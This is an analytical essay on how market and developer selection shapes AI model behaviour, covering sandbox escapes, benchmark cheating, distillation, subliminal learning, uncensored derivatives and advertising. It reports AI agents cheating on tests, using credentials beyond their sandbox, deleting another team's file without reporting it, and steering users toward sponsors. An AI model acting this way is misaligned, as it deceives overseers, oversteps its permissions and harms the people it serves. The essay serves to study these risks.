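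Such incidents are rare relative to the volume of use. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe as its four incidents, although most of those transcripts gave the model little opportunity for such behavior. hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitoring of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, found attempts to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. That could still mean up to 10,000 cases in every 100 million completions.

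Many customer complaints about AI agents are about overeagerness. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model sorted the reports, sometimes into more than one category, and labelled 43% as overeagerness, 17% as destructive actions, 6.6% as unauthorized access and 1.4% as misuse of credentials. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many uses went well, so they don't show how often agents misbehave. They do suggest that customers are annoyed when agents overstep on the customers' own systems.

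### Can persistence come without overstepping?

Anthropic's newer models suggest that developers can separate autonomy from control of resources. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

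Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the new model is also better at finding software vulnerabilities, a task that demands persistence. If overstepping were inseparable from persistence, sandbox escapes should have risen too, rather than fallen.

The drop may overstate the change in ordinary use, because a model that respects boundaries only when it suspects a test would produce the same 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had already acknowledged the limitation that models might recognize tests more often than the company believed.

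Trends at other companies are mixed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the exercise more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. Supply-chain attacks compromise a target through software or services it relies on. All the actions were simulated, and the testers had turned off the filters meant to block them. OpenAI later advertised this model as the best aligned in the world.

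The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security start-up Gray Swan, compares more companies. Gray Swan has run 20 models through 25 scenarios to measure the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, defeating the purpose of the task and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

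| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order of the best models means little. But the gap between 4% and 50% is far too large to be noise. All of these models are commercial products, so commercial pressure evidently doesn't force every company's models to the same level of cheating. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

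Cheating in these scenarios isn't power-seeking, and an agent could score 0% for cheating and still hoard access on a longer job. But there is some evidence that the two are linked. According to Faisal, Anthropic research from August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. If that holds generally, buyers who reward high scores could also select for power-seeking without wanting it.

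### Cheating raises the scores that sell models

Selection for cheating may begin before any customer uses a model, because developers and buyers both use test scores to compare models. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating raised some models' scores as much as fivefold. The actual advantage is probably smaller, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

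Under the strictest instructions not to cheat, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the warnings. An earlier audit by the American standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from one set of hacking tasks. The models and measures differed, but the gap is so wide that a low reported rate may reflect how hard the auditors looked.

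AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that the five models tested came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies with the lowest rates on Gray Swan's list. Models may be more likely to cheat on hacking tasks than in ordinary work, because finding an unintended way in is part of the skill these tasks test.

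Customers who accept whatever passes their tests may encourage cheating too, as a promise of acceptance did among Vaid's coding agents.

### Did buyers or developers react?

Developers reacted quickly to the incidents of 2026. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI stopped giving models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, and the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems.

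As with GPT-4o, the companies corrected the behaviour through redesign, which didn't require customers to leave, so the correction counts as transmission in the Price equation. Embarrassment, government attention or the companies' own concern about safety could each explain the redesign. Customers had seen little of the behaviour themselves, because the incidents happened in evaluations and internal use.

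It is much harder to tell whether models that cheat less win more business. Gray Swan launched its tracker on December 1, 2026, too late to explain any sales so far. The models with low cheating rates also tend to be among the most capable, so their popularity wouldn't show that buyers care about cheating. Moonshot's Kimi K3 attracted more customers than the company could serve, although Moonshot admitted that the model made unexpected decisions on users' behalf.

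Buyers' preference for low prices could make cheating more common even if no buyer favours models that cheat. Closed models from four large companies fell from 62% to 23% of OpenRouter's tokens between January and July 2026, as cheaper models grew. If the closed models cheated in 10% of runs on average and the others in 30%, which is about the middle of Gray Swan's range for open-weight models, the average cheating rate, weighted by use, would have risen from 17.6% to 25.4%. The 10% and 30% averages are invented, and two of the worst scores on the tracker belong to closed models.

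Customers notice restrictions that get in their way. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks or biological harm. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post on a programmer's blog, paddo (2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on a coding benchmark because of safeguards that interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In July, users insisted that Fable 5 had become less intelligent, when in fact a filter was passing its hardest tasks to an older model.

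Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to Pogorelec, and Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before. Better filters could block fewer requests without weakening protection. Complaints about blocked requests give a company good reason to build such filters, but also a reason to loosen the ones it has. These safeguards limit what users can do, rather than what the model itself does, but a model that stops at every boundary would annoy customers in much the same way.

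Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) discusses safety and alignment alongside speed, price and performance. The company evidently expects some readers to care about safety and alignment, but a launch page can't show how many of them would pay more or accept a slower agent to get them.

### How a lineage gets resources

A lineage of AI models can acquire enormous resources without any of the models seeking them. Wheat covers more farmland than any other crop because people want bread. Similarly, a model that does its work and stops when told to can bring in revenue that pays for training its successor.

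Theft could add very little compared with that revenue, so the safest way for a successful commercial lineage to get more computing power is to keep its customers. Suppose a lineage earns $10 billion a year and its developer spends 40% of that, or $4 billion, on computing. If a model secretly diverted $1 million to its successor, it would add 0.025% to the computing budget. If discovery cost the company 1% of its revenue, that budget would fall by $40 million, so the theft would pay only if the chance of discovery were below 2.5%.

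This restraint depends on having revenue to lose. A derivative released anonymously has no such revenue, so a scandal does it much less harm. The calculation also leaves out what the developer does with the money. A company can become very powerful by selling obedient models, and that power belongs to its managers and owners.

### Agents that pay their own bills

An agent that earned money and spent it on its own computing would depend less on an owner's approval. If it also paid for altered copies of itself, feral evolution could begin. Acquiring extra resources would then directly increase an agent's chances of survival.

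The cost of keeping an agent running depends heavily on the model. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. An agent that read 5 million tokens a day and wrote 200,000 would cost $48 a day, or about $17,500 a year. At $0.23 per million tokens, the average price of open models in mid-2025, the same volume would cost about $1.20 a day, so a weaker agent that earned less might still cover its costs.

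One group of actions that Anthropic studied involved agents trading cryptocurrency for profit. These actions scored 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. Even if they were, trading for an owner who keeps the profit and pays the bills is ordinary delegated autonomy. The study doesn't identify who pays for an agent's computing, so it doesn't show how many agents support themselves or for how long.

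Self-funding agents may struggle. Anyone can run the same public model, so more agents will pursue any easy source of profit until earnings barely cover the cost of computing. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, the average agent that paid for its own tokens was losing money even after selection. A self-funding agent also needs a payment provider and a computing supplier, and either can cut it off.

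*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) assesses self-replication as one of five risks, along with cyberattacks, manipulation, strategic deception and uncontrolled AI research. Laboratory tests can show whether an agent is able to copy itself, but outside the laboratory it would also have to pay to run the copies.

### What would show selection for power-seeking?

To show that the market selects for power-seeking, researchers would need to measure how often each model takes access or resources that its task doesn't require, whether models that do so more often gain usage faster, and whether their successors inherit the behavior. They would also have to control for capability, price and distribution. Otherwise, they could credit power-seeking for growth that came from a model's capability or its company's large sales force.

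The remedy would depend on whether buyers rewarded power-seeking itself or only something tied to it, such as finishing more tasks. If they rewarded only task completion, the market pressure toward power-seeking would weaken once developers learned to train persistence without it, as Anthropic may have done with Mythos 5.2. But a developer that removed power-seeking would lose customers if buyers wanted the trait itself.

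There is strong evidence of demand for delegated autonomy and decent evidence that cheating raises test scores, but neither establishes that customers reward agents for acquiring power beyond the task. Gray Swan measures cheating but not sales, and Anthropic's study of autonomy measures what users delegate but not how often agents go beyond that.

Fable and Mythos share the same weights, but comparing their sales can't settle the question because only approved organizations can buy Mythos. Developers could learn more from their own usage records by tracking what customers do after their agents overstep. The market would be punishing the behaviour if those customers left or went back to approving each action, and rewarding it if they gave their agents more access.

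## Which models are copied and built upon?

A popular model has descendants only if developers make something from it. The owner of a closed model controls most of the ways to do this, so outsiders see little beyond the release of a successor. Anyone can build on an open-weight model, and many developers publish the result and name the model they started from. Open models therefore provide the best public record of which models are copied and built upon.

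The most popular way to build on an existing model is fine-tuning, in which a developer continues to train it on new examples. A variant that takes less computing power leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them, so the new model has several parents. Compression, usually by quantization, stores each weight less precisely, producing a near copy that fits on a smaller computer. Distillation and training a successor from scratch also produce descendants, but these don't inherit the original model's weights.

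*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) analyzes downloads from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. Fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of downloads, models given more general training for 16%, and compressed models for 4%. About 7% of downloads were of models that developers had modified in two or more rounds.

### Family trees without behaviour

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. People who upload a model can label it with its parent and the method they used, and the paper builds family trees from these labels. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, five were fine-tuned and the rest were compressed. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had children of their own. Some other families run to nearly 40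 generations.

The researchers measured family resemblance by comparing the models' labels, such as licence, language, task and software library. Models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs, as we would expect if models inherit traits. But the labels don't describe how a model behaves, so a model that flatters its users and one that doesn't would count as identical if their labels matched.

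Siblings also resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which is odd if children inherit labels with random changes. Suppose each child replaces a given label with probability $m$, always with the same new value. A child then matches its parent with probability $1-m$, and two siblings match each other with probability $(1-m)^2+m^2$. Siblings are more likely to match each other than their parent only when $m$ exceeds one half.

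Only 15% of children changed licence and 23% changed task, so in this simple model those labels would make siblings less alike than parent and child. The extra likeness between siblings probably comes from labels that most children change in the same way, such as those that training software fills in. It could also come from a few large families in which nearly every child makes the same change.

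When licences changed, they mostly went from restrictive company licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, to permissive ones such as Apache 2.0. Some of these changes seem to break the parent model's terms, since Gemma's licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on the agreement too. Derivatives also listed fewer languages than their parents and shifted towards English. Their documentation was about half as long, and in about 30% of cases it contained a phrase such as "automatically generated".

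Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressures and developers' habits drive these trends. But the trends are all changes between parent and child models, so they belong to the transmission term of the Price equation. Selection would mean that models with permissive licences or short documentation had more offspring, which can't be inferred from the direction of these changes.

Software writes much of the documentation, so convenience explains well why it has become thinner. Licences could have drifted because of a demand for openness, or because uploaders pick a familiar licence without reading the old one. The ten largest families grew slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, but both fads and useful inventions often spread this way.

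### Why so many models descend from Qwen

The family of open language models that developers most often build on has changed twice in a little over two years. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted new derivatives, meaning models built from existing ones, of about 1,500 leading open language models. It excluded compressed re-uploads and anything with five or fewer downloads. Models from the French company Mistral accounted for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Llama reached 44% in August 2024. By February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen had 69% and Llama had 11%.

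The number of derivatives credited to a model depends on how they are counted. Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 Hugging Face report that puts Qwen at 151,448 derivatives, Google's models at 82,506, and Llama at less than a quarter of Qwen's total. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* suggests one reason for such gaps, reporting that by mid-2025, 113,000 models used Qwen as a base but over 200,000 repositories carried a Qwen tag.

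Most repositories on the site also get little use. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, 1.5% of them account for 99.2% of downloads. A model family can therefore be very large even if almost none of its models are used.

The analyst firm theCUBE Research attributes Qwen's lead to regular releases, a wide range of sizes and generally permissive licences. The range of sizes has the strongest support, which comes from a comparison with DeepSeek. In June 2025 DeepSeek's V3 and R1 produced up to 75.6% of the tokens from leading open models on OpenRouter, but DeepSeek had only about 6,000 derivatives by mid-2025, roughly a twentieth of Qwen's total.

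R1 has 671 billion weights, which would take up more than 1,300 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each, compared with 16 for a model with 8 billion weights. Training takes even more memory. Customers can rent R1 by the token without owning this hardware, but retraining it requires a lot of hardware. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights received about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and Qwen had the largest share of that market.

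The licence probably matters less, at least to hobbyists. Llama and Gemma each kept about a 10% share of new derivatives despite their restrictions, and some people who built on such models dropped the licence terms. Companies with lawyers may be more careful about following them.

Quality matters too, but it can't explain Qwen's lead over DeepSeek. DeepSeek's V3 put Chinese open models ahead of American ones in Chatbot Arena's ratings in December 2024, yet Qwen gained most of the derivatives. Timing also helped Qwen. Qwen 3 came out in April 2025, the same month as Llama 4, and Llama's use collapsed afterwards.

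Builders left Llama more slowly than users did. Counting only the ten most-used open models each month, Llama's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. Half a year later, it was still the base for 11% of new derivatives. Builders have training scripts, test results and working habits tied to a particular model, so they probably have more to lose by switching than people who only send requests to one.

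The third-largest source of derivatives in the August report is Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-train versions of other developers' models. A popular base model attracts such versions, which can make it a more convenient choice for the next person.

### Derivatives without safety training

Some builders deliberately remove the training that the original developer added to make a model refuse harmful requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for such models. It found 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. With merges and harmful datasets, the total was 12,360 repositories. That is less than 1% of the site, but the search relied on keywords and known producers, so it will have missed some.

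Other counts also show rapid growth. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) tested 20 modified models and found that they complied with unsafe requests much more often than unmodified models, which complied with 19.2% of them.

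The use of these models is much harder to measure, because they can run on private computers that no developer monitors. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended one, and classified 25% as explicitly malicious. Together the applications had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, an average of about seven each. Most therefore have little visible following, though criminals who use them have no reason to give them stars. Security researchers and police also have legitimate uses for models that don't refuse.

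Much of the growth in supply came from new software that made originals much easier to produce. Producers published about 89 originals a month until the software appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. In evolutionary terms, the software raised the mutation rate. New applications had begun to multiply several months earlier, as the models became easier to install, and that rise is better evidence of demand than the growth in originals.

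Neither figure shows that losing safety training raises a model's fitness. The originals had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, but to tell whether that is high, we would need the average for similar models that kept their safety training. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. Models without safety training made up most of the output of two of these accounts, but only 6% for the third, which compresses models of all kinds.

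Copying makes such models hard to withdraw. If a host had a 90% chance of finding and removing each offending repository, independently of the others, a model with one repository would have a 10% chance of remaining available, and a model with an original and two copies would have a 27% chance. Copies on other sites would raise that chance further.

### Descent through outputs

Family trees built from parent labels miss most distillation. DeepSeek trained versions of Qwen and Llama on text generated by R1, so these models got much of their behaviour from R1 even though their weights came from Qwen or Llama. By May 2026 people had downloaded the largest of these Qwen versions 24.7 million times, almost as often as R1. Counting only DeepSeek's few thousand labelled derivatives therefore understates its influence on later models.

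Other companies can build on a closed model without its developer's consent. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a legitimate method that companies routinely use on their own models, but accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using it illicitly on Claude. It says the three Chinese companies generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee the same month, according to Just Security. None of the three had publicly answered Anthropic's accusation when TechInformed reported on it.

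Governments joined the dispute in September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* describes an official advisory of September 8 and adds that Anthropic had by then attributed campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese laboratories. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models. OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on September 30, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

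The accusers compete with the companies they accuse. Even if every allegation is true, the disclosures don't show how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation. There is some evidence that developers think distillation helps. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

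Unauthorised distillation weakens the link between how well a model sells and how widely its traits spread. If a rival's model acquires Claude's way of writing code, that trait has spread, but the rival earns the revenue. The copier also chooses which questions to ask. Someone who collects millions of answers about programming may reproduce the original's skill without its refusals, because few programming questions call for a refusal.

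### Traits in strings of numbers

A student model can also inherit traits that its developer never asked about. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, subliminal learning, in 2025, and *Nature* published a later version of their study in 2026. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) recounts how the experimenters told a teacher model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, filtered out anything that referred to the trait, and trained a student on the remaining numbers. The student came to prefer owls as well.

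*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) warns that a student model could inherit misalignment from a dataset that contains no misaligned text. A developer who checked the data before training would not detect the problem.

In the original experiments the effect depended on teacher and student sharing a starting model. A simplified calculation shows why that helps. Suppose both start from the same weights, and the teacher's new preference shifts its weights by a small amount $\delta$. Its outputs on any set of prompts then change by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared gap between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. The overlap between the two shifts is

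$$\delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's new preference, and usually moves towards it, whatever the prompts are about. This guarantee doesn't hold if the two models start from different weights, because their matrices are then different.

Later work has loosened the condition. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small models to favour an animal, then trained other models, the students, on numbers the first models had written. A run counted as clear transfer if the student favoured the animal more than any control student did. The first four rows of the table compare models within the Pythia family, and the last compares Pythia models with models from the OLMo family.

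| What teacher and student share | Runs with clear transfer | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial random weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Neither, and a different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer therefore doesn't strictly require a shared starting model, but transfer through numbers was far stronger with one. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's ability to use language. Pairs that shared a starting model had no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word rather than from its text, but outsiders who distil a closed model usually have only its text.

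Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites a finding that the inherited trait disappears when the system prompt differs between training and testing. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a popular way of training adapters, but Tang and colleagues also produced it by training all of a model's weights. Their experiments covered only preferences for animals, trees and colours, mostly in models thousands of times smaller than R1.

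If these results carry over to commercial models, hidden traits should pass most easily when a company distils one of its large models into a smaller one with the same ancestry. A rival who starts from different weights would copy mainly the traits visible in the text. This isn't certain, because Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose that researchers had filtered. Developers can still test the student model after training, which may reveal a trait that nobody could find in the data.

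### Prompts that ask for another copy

Text can spread between models without any training. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes chatbot personas that, from April 2025 onwards, drew users into intense relationships and then into joint projects. One kind of project was posting "seeds", short prompts designed to bring out a similar persona in another conversation. Lopez traces nearly all the personas to ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o, and says that users often carried them to other models, frequently at the chatbot's suggestion.

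Seeds could evolve much as chain letters do. Their wording varies, a persona that one seed brings out may write another like it, and wordings that get more users to post them will leave more copies. This would not require the persona to want anything. If it happens, selection will favor seeds that get people to post them, a trait that has little to do with helping those people.

The evidence is weak. Lopez searched public posts, which leave out people who ignored such a chatbot or kept their conversations private. Many similar seeds don't prove that one descended from another, because the same model can independently produce similar text for thousands of users. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) praises the search but rejects two of the essay's main claims. *Persona Parasitology* considers what the comparison with parasites predicts and concedes important differences.

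The missing number is $R$, the average number of new seeds each posted seed leads to. If chatbots produce $n$ seeds without this kind of prompting and $R$ is below 1, the total approaches $n/(1-R)$. With $R=0.5$, 100 spontaneous seeds result in a total of 200, and the posts stop soon after the spontaneous seeds do. Seeds can keep spreading by themselves only if $R$ is above 1.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, which provides a rough test. If seeds became rare afterwards, GPT-4o was probably producing most of them. The case for selection would be much stronger if seeds kept multiplying on other models and the most copied wordings were also the best at getting users to post.

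### Do builders want what buyers want?

Builders and buyers both want capable, low-cost models. Lambert and Brand find that the available measures of use correlate strongly with downloads, and Chinese open models gained on American ones in downloads, derivatives and OpenRouter tokens at about the same time. But many buyers chose DeepSeek's giant models while builders mostly chose smaller ones from Qwen, so builders also favour models that are small and easy to change.

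Builders can retrain a model if they dislike how it behaves, so they have little reason to avoid a sycophantic one. However, the sycophancy may remain if the new training doesn't address it. There is no good evidence that builders favour sycophantic or power-seeking models, because model family trees record labels and not behaviour.

The two markets could favor opposite approaches to safety training. A bank wants a model that keeps refusing under pressure, while a builder wants one that is easy to train further. Researchers are trying to make safety training harder to remove. If their methods also make ordinary fine-tuning harder, developers will build fewer new models from the safer one.

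## Who can change what the market rewards?

In the March 2026 Marginal Revolution post *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that the selection pressures on AI models are relatively benign. A customer who likes a model will probably buy its successor, influence others to do the same and help pay for the infrastructure around it. Consumers therefore select for usefulness, and also for sycophancy. Armed forces select for effectiveness, which may include killing people, and for extreme obedience. Cowen sees military models as the larger risk, but expects the harm to come from evil or mistaken humans rather than from the models' own tendencies.

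The claim about consumers fits the evidence on what programmers choose and how people respond to flattery. It is less clear that this is benign, since flattery also made people less willing to apologize.

Cowen contrasts AI with human mating. Some women may prefer "cads", men who sleep around. If their sons do the same, the women's genes spread, so the preference can persist even though it makes the women worse off. Cowen thinks nothing comparable happens with AI, and customers indeed don't inherit their taste in models from the models. But a model may change its users' tastes. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it. If use strengthens the preference for flattery, demand for it could reinforce itself without genetic inheritance, though three weeks is too short to show that it does.

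The claim about armed forces is weak for a different reason, because a very obedient model may do things nobody ordered. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) warns of "AI henchmen", agents so loyal that they would break the law whenever they realized it would benefit the person they serve. The lawbreaking would come from the model's own tendency, and could happen even if its owner were neither evil nor mistaken.

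Armed forces don't want unlimited obedience either. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a military benchmark, is designed to test whether models can tell lawful military conduct from prohibited violence. It still counts any refusal of a legitimate question as a failure. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 almost never refused, while DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine categories of military doctrine.

The largest gap in Cowen's argument is harm to people who aren't buyers at all. Suppose a behaviour is worth $b$ to the buyer, costs the buyer $h$, and costs other people $x$. The buyer wants it whenever $b > h$. If courts, regulators or public anger make the buyer bear a share $\lambda$ of the harm to others, the buyer wants it only when

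$$b > h + \lambda x$$

An agent that saves $100 for its owner and costs a stranger $300 is a good purchase for the owner unless $\lambda$ is at least a third. For many small harms, $\lambda$ is close to zero.

### Four ways to charge for a model

The way a developer charges also affects which behaviours are profitable.

| Payment | Effect of an extra hour of use on profit | What brings in more money |
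|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Negative, unless it makes renewal more likely | Renewals and upgrades |
| Charge per token | Positive | Longer answers and longer-running agents |
| Advertising | Positive if the ads earn more than the answers cost | Frequent visits and conversations about things to buy |
| Business contract | Depends on the terms | Renewal by a manager who may never use the model |

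A company that sells tokens can pad its bills much as a garage can, because the customer sees the total but rarely knows whether the agent needed every step it took. Programmers can limit the padding by comparing what the same job costs with different models. But buyers who look only at the bill can push models to give answers that are too short. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, a charge for tokens shortened the answers until most of them were wrong.

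Business contracts reward reliability, but the company that signs the contract also writes the model's instructions, which affect its own customers. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a travel site's assistant had instructions that named three sponsoring airlines. A user wanted to fly to Mumbai and had two options, and the sponsor's flight cost roughly twice as much as the other. Ten open-weight models recommended the sponsor's flight 46.9% of the time, and two older OpenAI models did so 53% of the time.

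In a harsher test, the assistant had instructions to promote payday lenders, and the user said they were in financial distress. The OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. The scoring used a keyword search, which would also have counted a warning against a lender as promotion. A manual check suggested that this was rare.

These models did what the paying company wanted at the expense of the person they were talking to. When users began by asking for a neutral comparison table, recommendations of the sponsored flight fell to 1% for the open-weight models and to zero for OpenAI's. This defence is easy to use, but people who don't suspect a sponsor have little reason to try it.

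### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI started testing ads on February 9, 2026, with U.S. adults on ChatGPT's free tier or Go, its $8-a-month plan. By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the ad business was earning at an annual rate of $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday.

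Ad revenue of $3 billion a year comes to $2.50 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. A Go subscription costs $96 a year, as much as the ads bring in from about 38 average users. The real gap is smaller because many users never see an ad. Even so, OpenAI currently gains far more from turning a free user into a subscriber than from showing that user a few more ads.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, derive the rule that a company should show an ad only when the immediate payment exceeds the long-term value of an answer without one. In a simplified version where an ad earns one cent and a subscription is worth $96, the ad-free answer is worth more if it raises the chance of a subscription by more than about one in 10,000. Users also set some limits. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) finds that people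 accept ads as a compromise between free and paid services but engage less when the ads intrude.

In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads will be labelled and separate, that they won't influence answers, and that the company doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. During the test, OpenAI also kept ads away from users under 18 and from topics such as health and politics. The ad system infers what a user wants from several turns of conversation and then runs an auction, as Osmundson (2026) describes in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. Advertisers can pay for views or clicks, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*.

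An experiment on book recommendations gives some idea of what breaking the promise about answers would be worth. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 readers choose an eBook from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles, chosen at random, were secretly sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that moved sponsored books up the results, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, which wasn't significantly higher. With a chatbot instructed to persuade, 61.2% did. An advertiser that paid per sale would get more than twice as many sales from persuasion as from placement.

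Customers might not punish a company for this. Participants rated the chatbots above the search engine for satisfaction, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept their book instead of taking a dollar about as often as the others. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. When the chatbot was told to hide its intentions, the share was still 40.7%, and few people could identify what it had promoted. Some people changed their minds only after the researchers revealed the sponsorship, when the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points.

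In March, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust. That is reassuring about ads that users can see, but Salvi and colleagues' results suggest that the same measures might not detect steering inside the answers.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI as the ads began, expected the first version of the ads to follow the company's principles. She worried that advertising revenue would later give the company "strong incentives to override its own rules", SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports. She proposed paying for free access with profits from other customers, setting up oversight with real authority, or putting users' data under a trust with a legal duty to them. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* suggests independent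 audits, a ban on paid influence over responses, and a strict separation between the staff who optimize ads and those who align models. The separation would make it harder for ad revenue to end up in a model's reward signal.

*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) points out that capping advertising reduces commercial interference but also takes away revenue that can make a better free model worth providing.

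### Do subscriptions remove the incentive to hold attention?

Anthropic sells subscriptions and business contracts and keeps Claude free of ads. Its *Claude is a space to think* argues that even clearly separated ads would reward the company when users spend more time with Claude and return more often, although the most useful conversation may be short. Anthropic advertised this position during the Super Bowl, so it evidently thinks the position also attracts customers.

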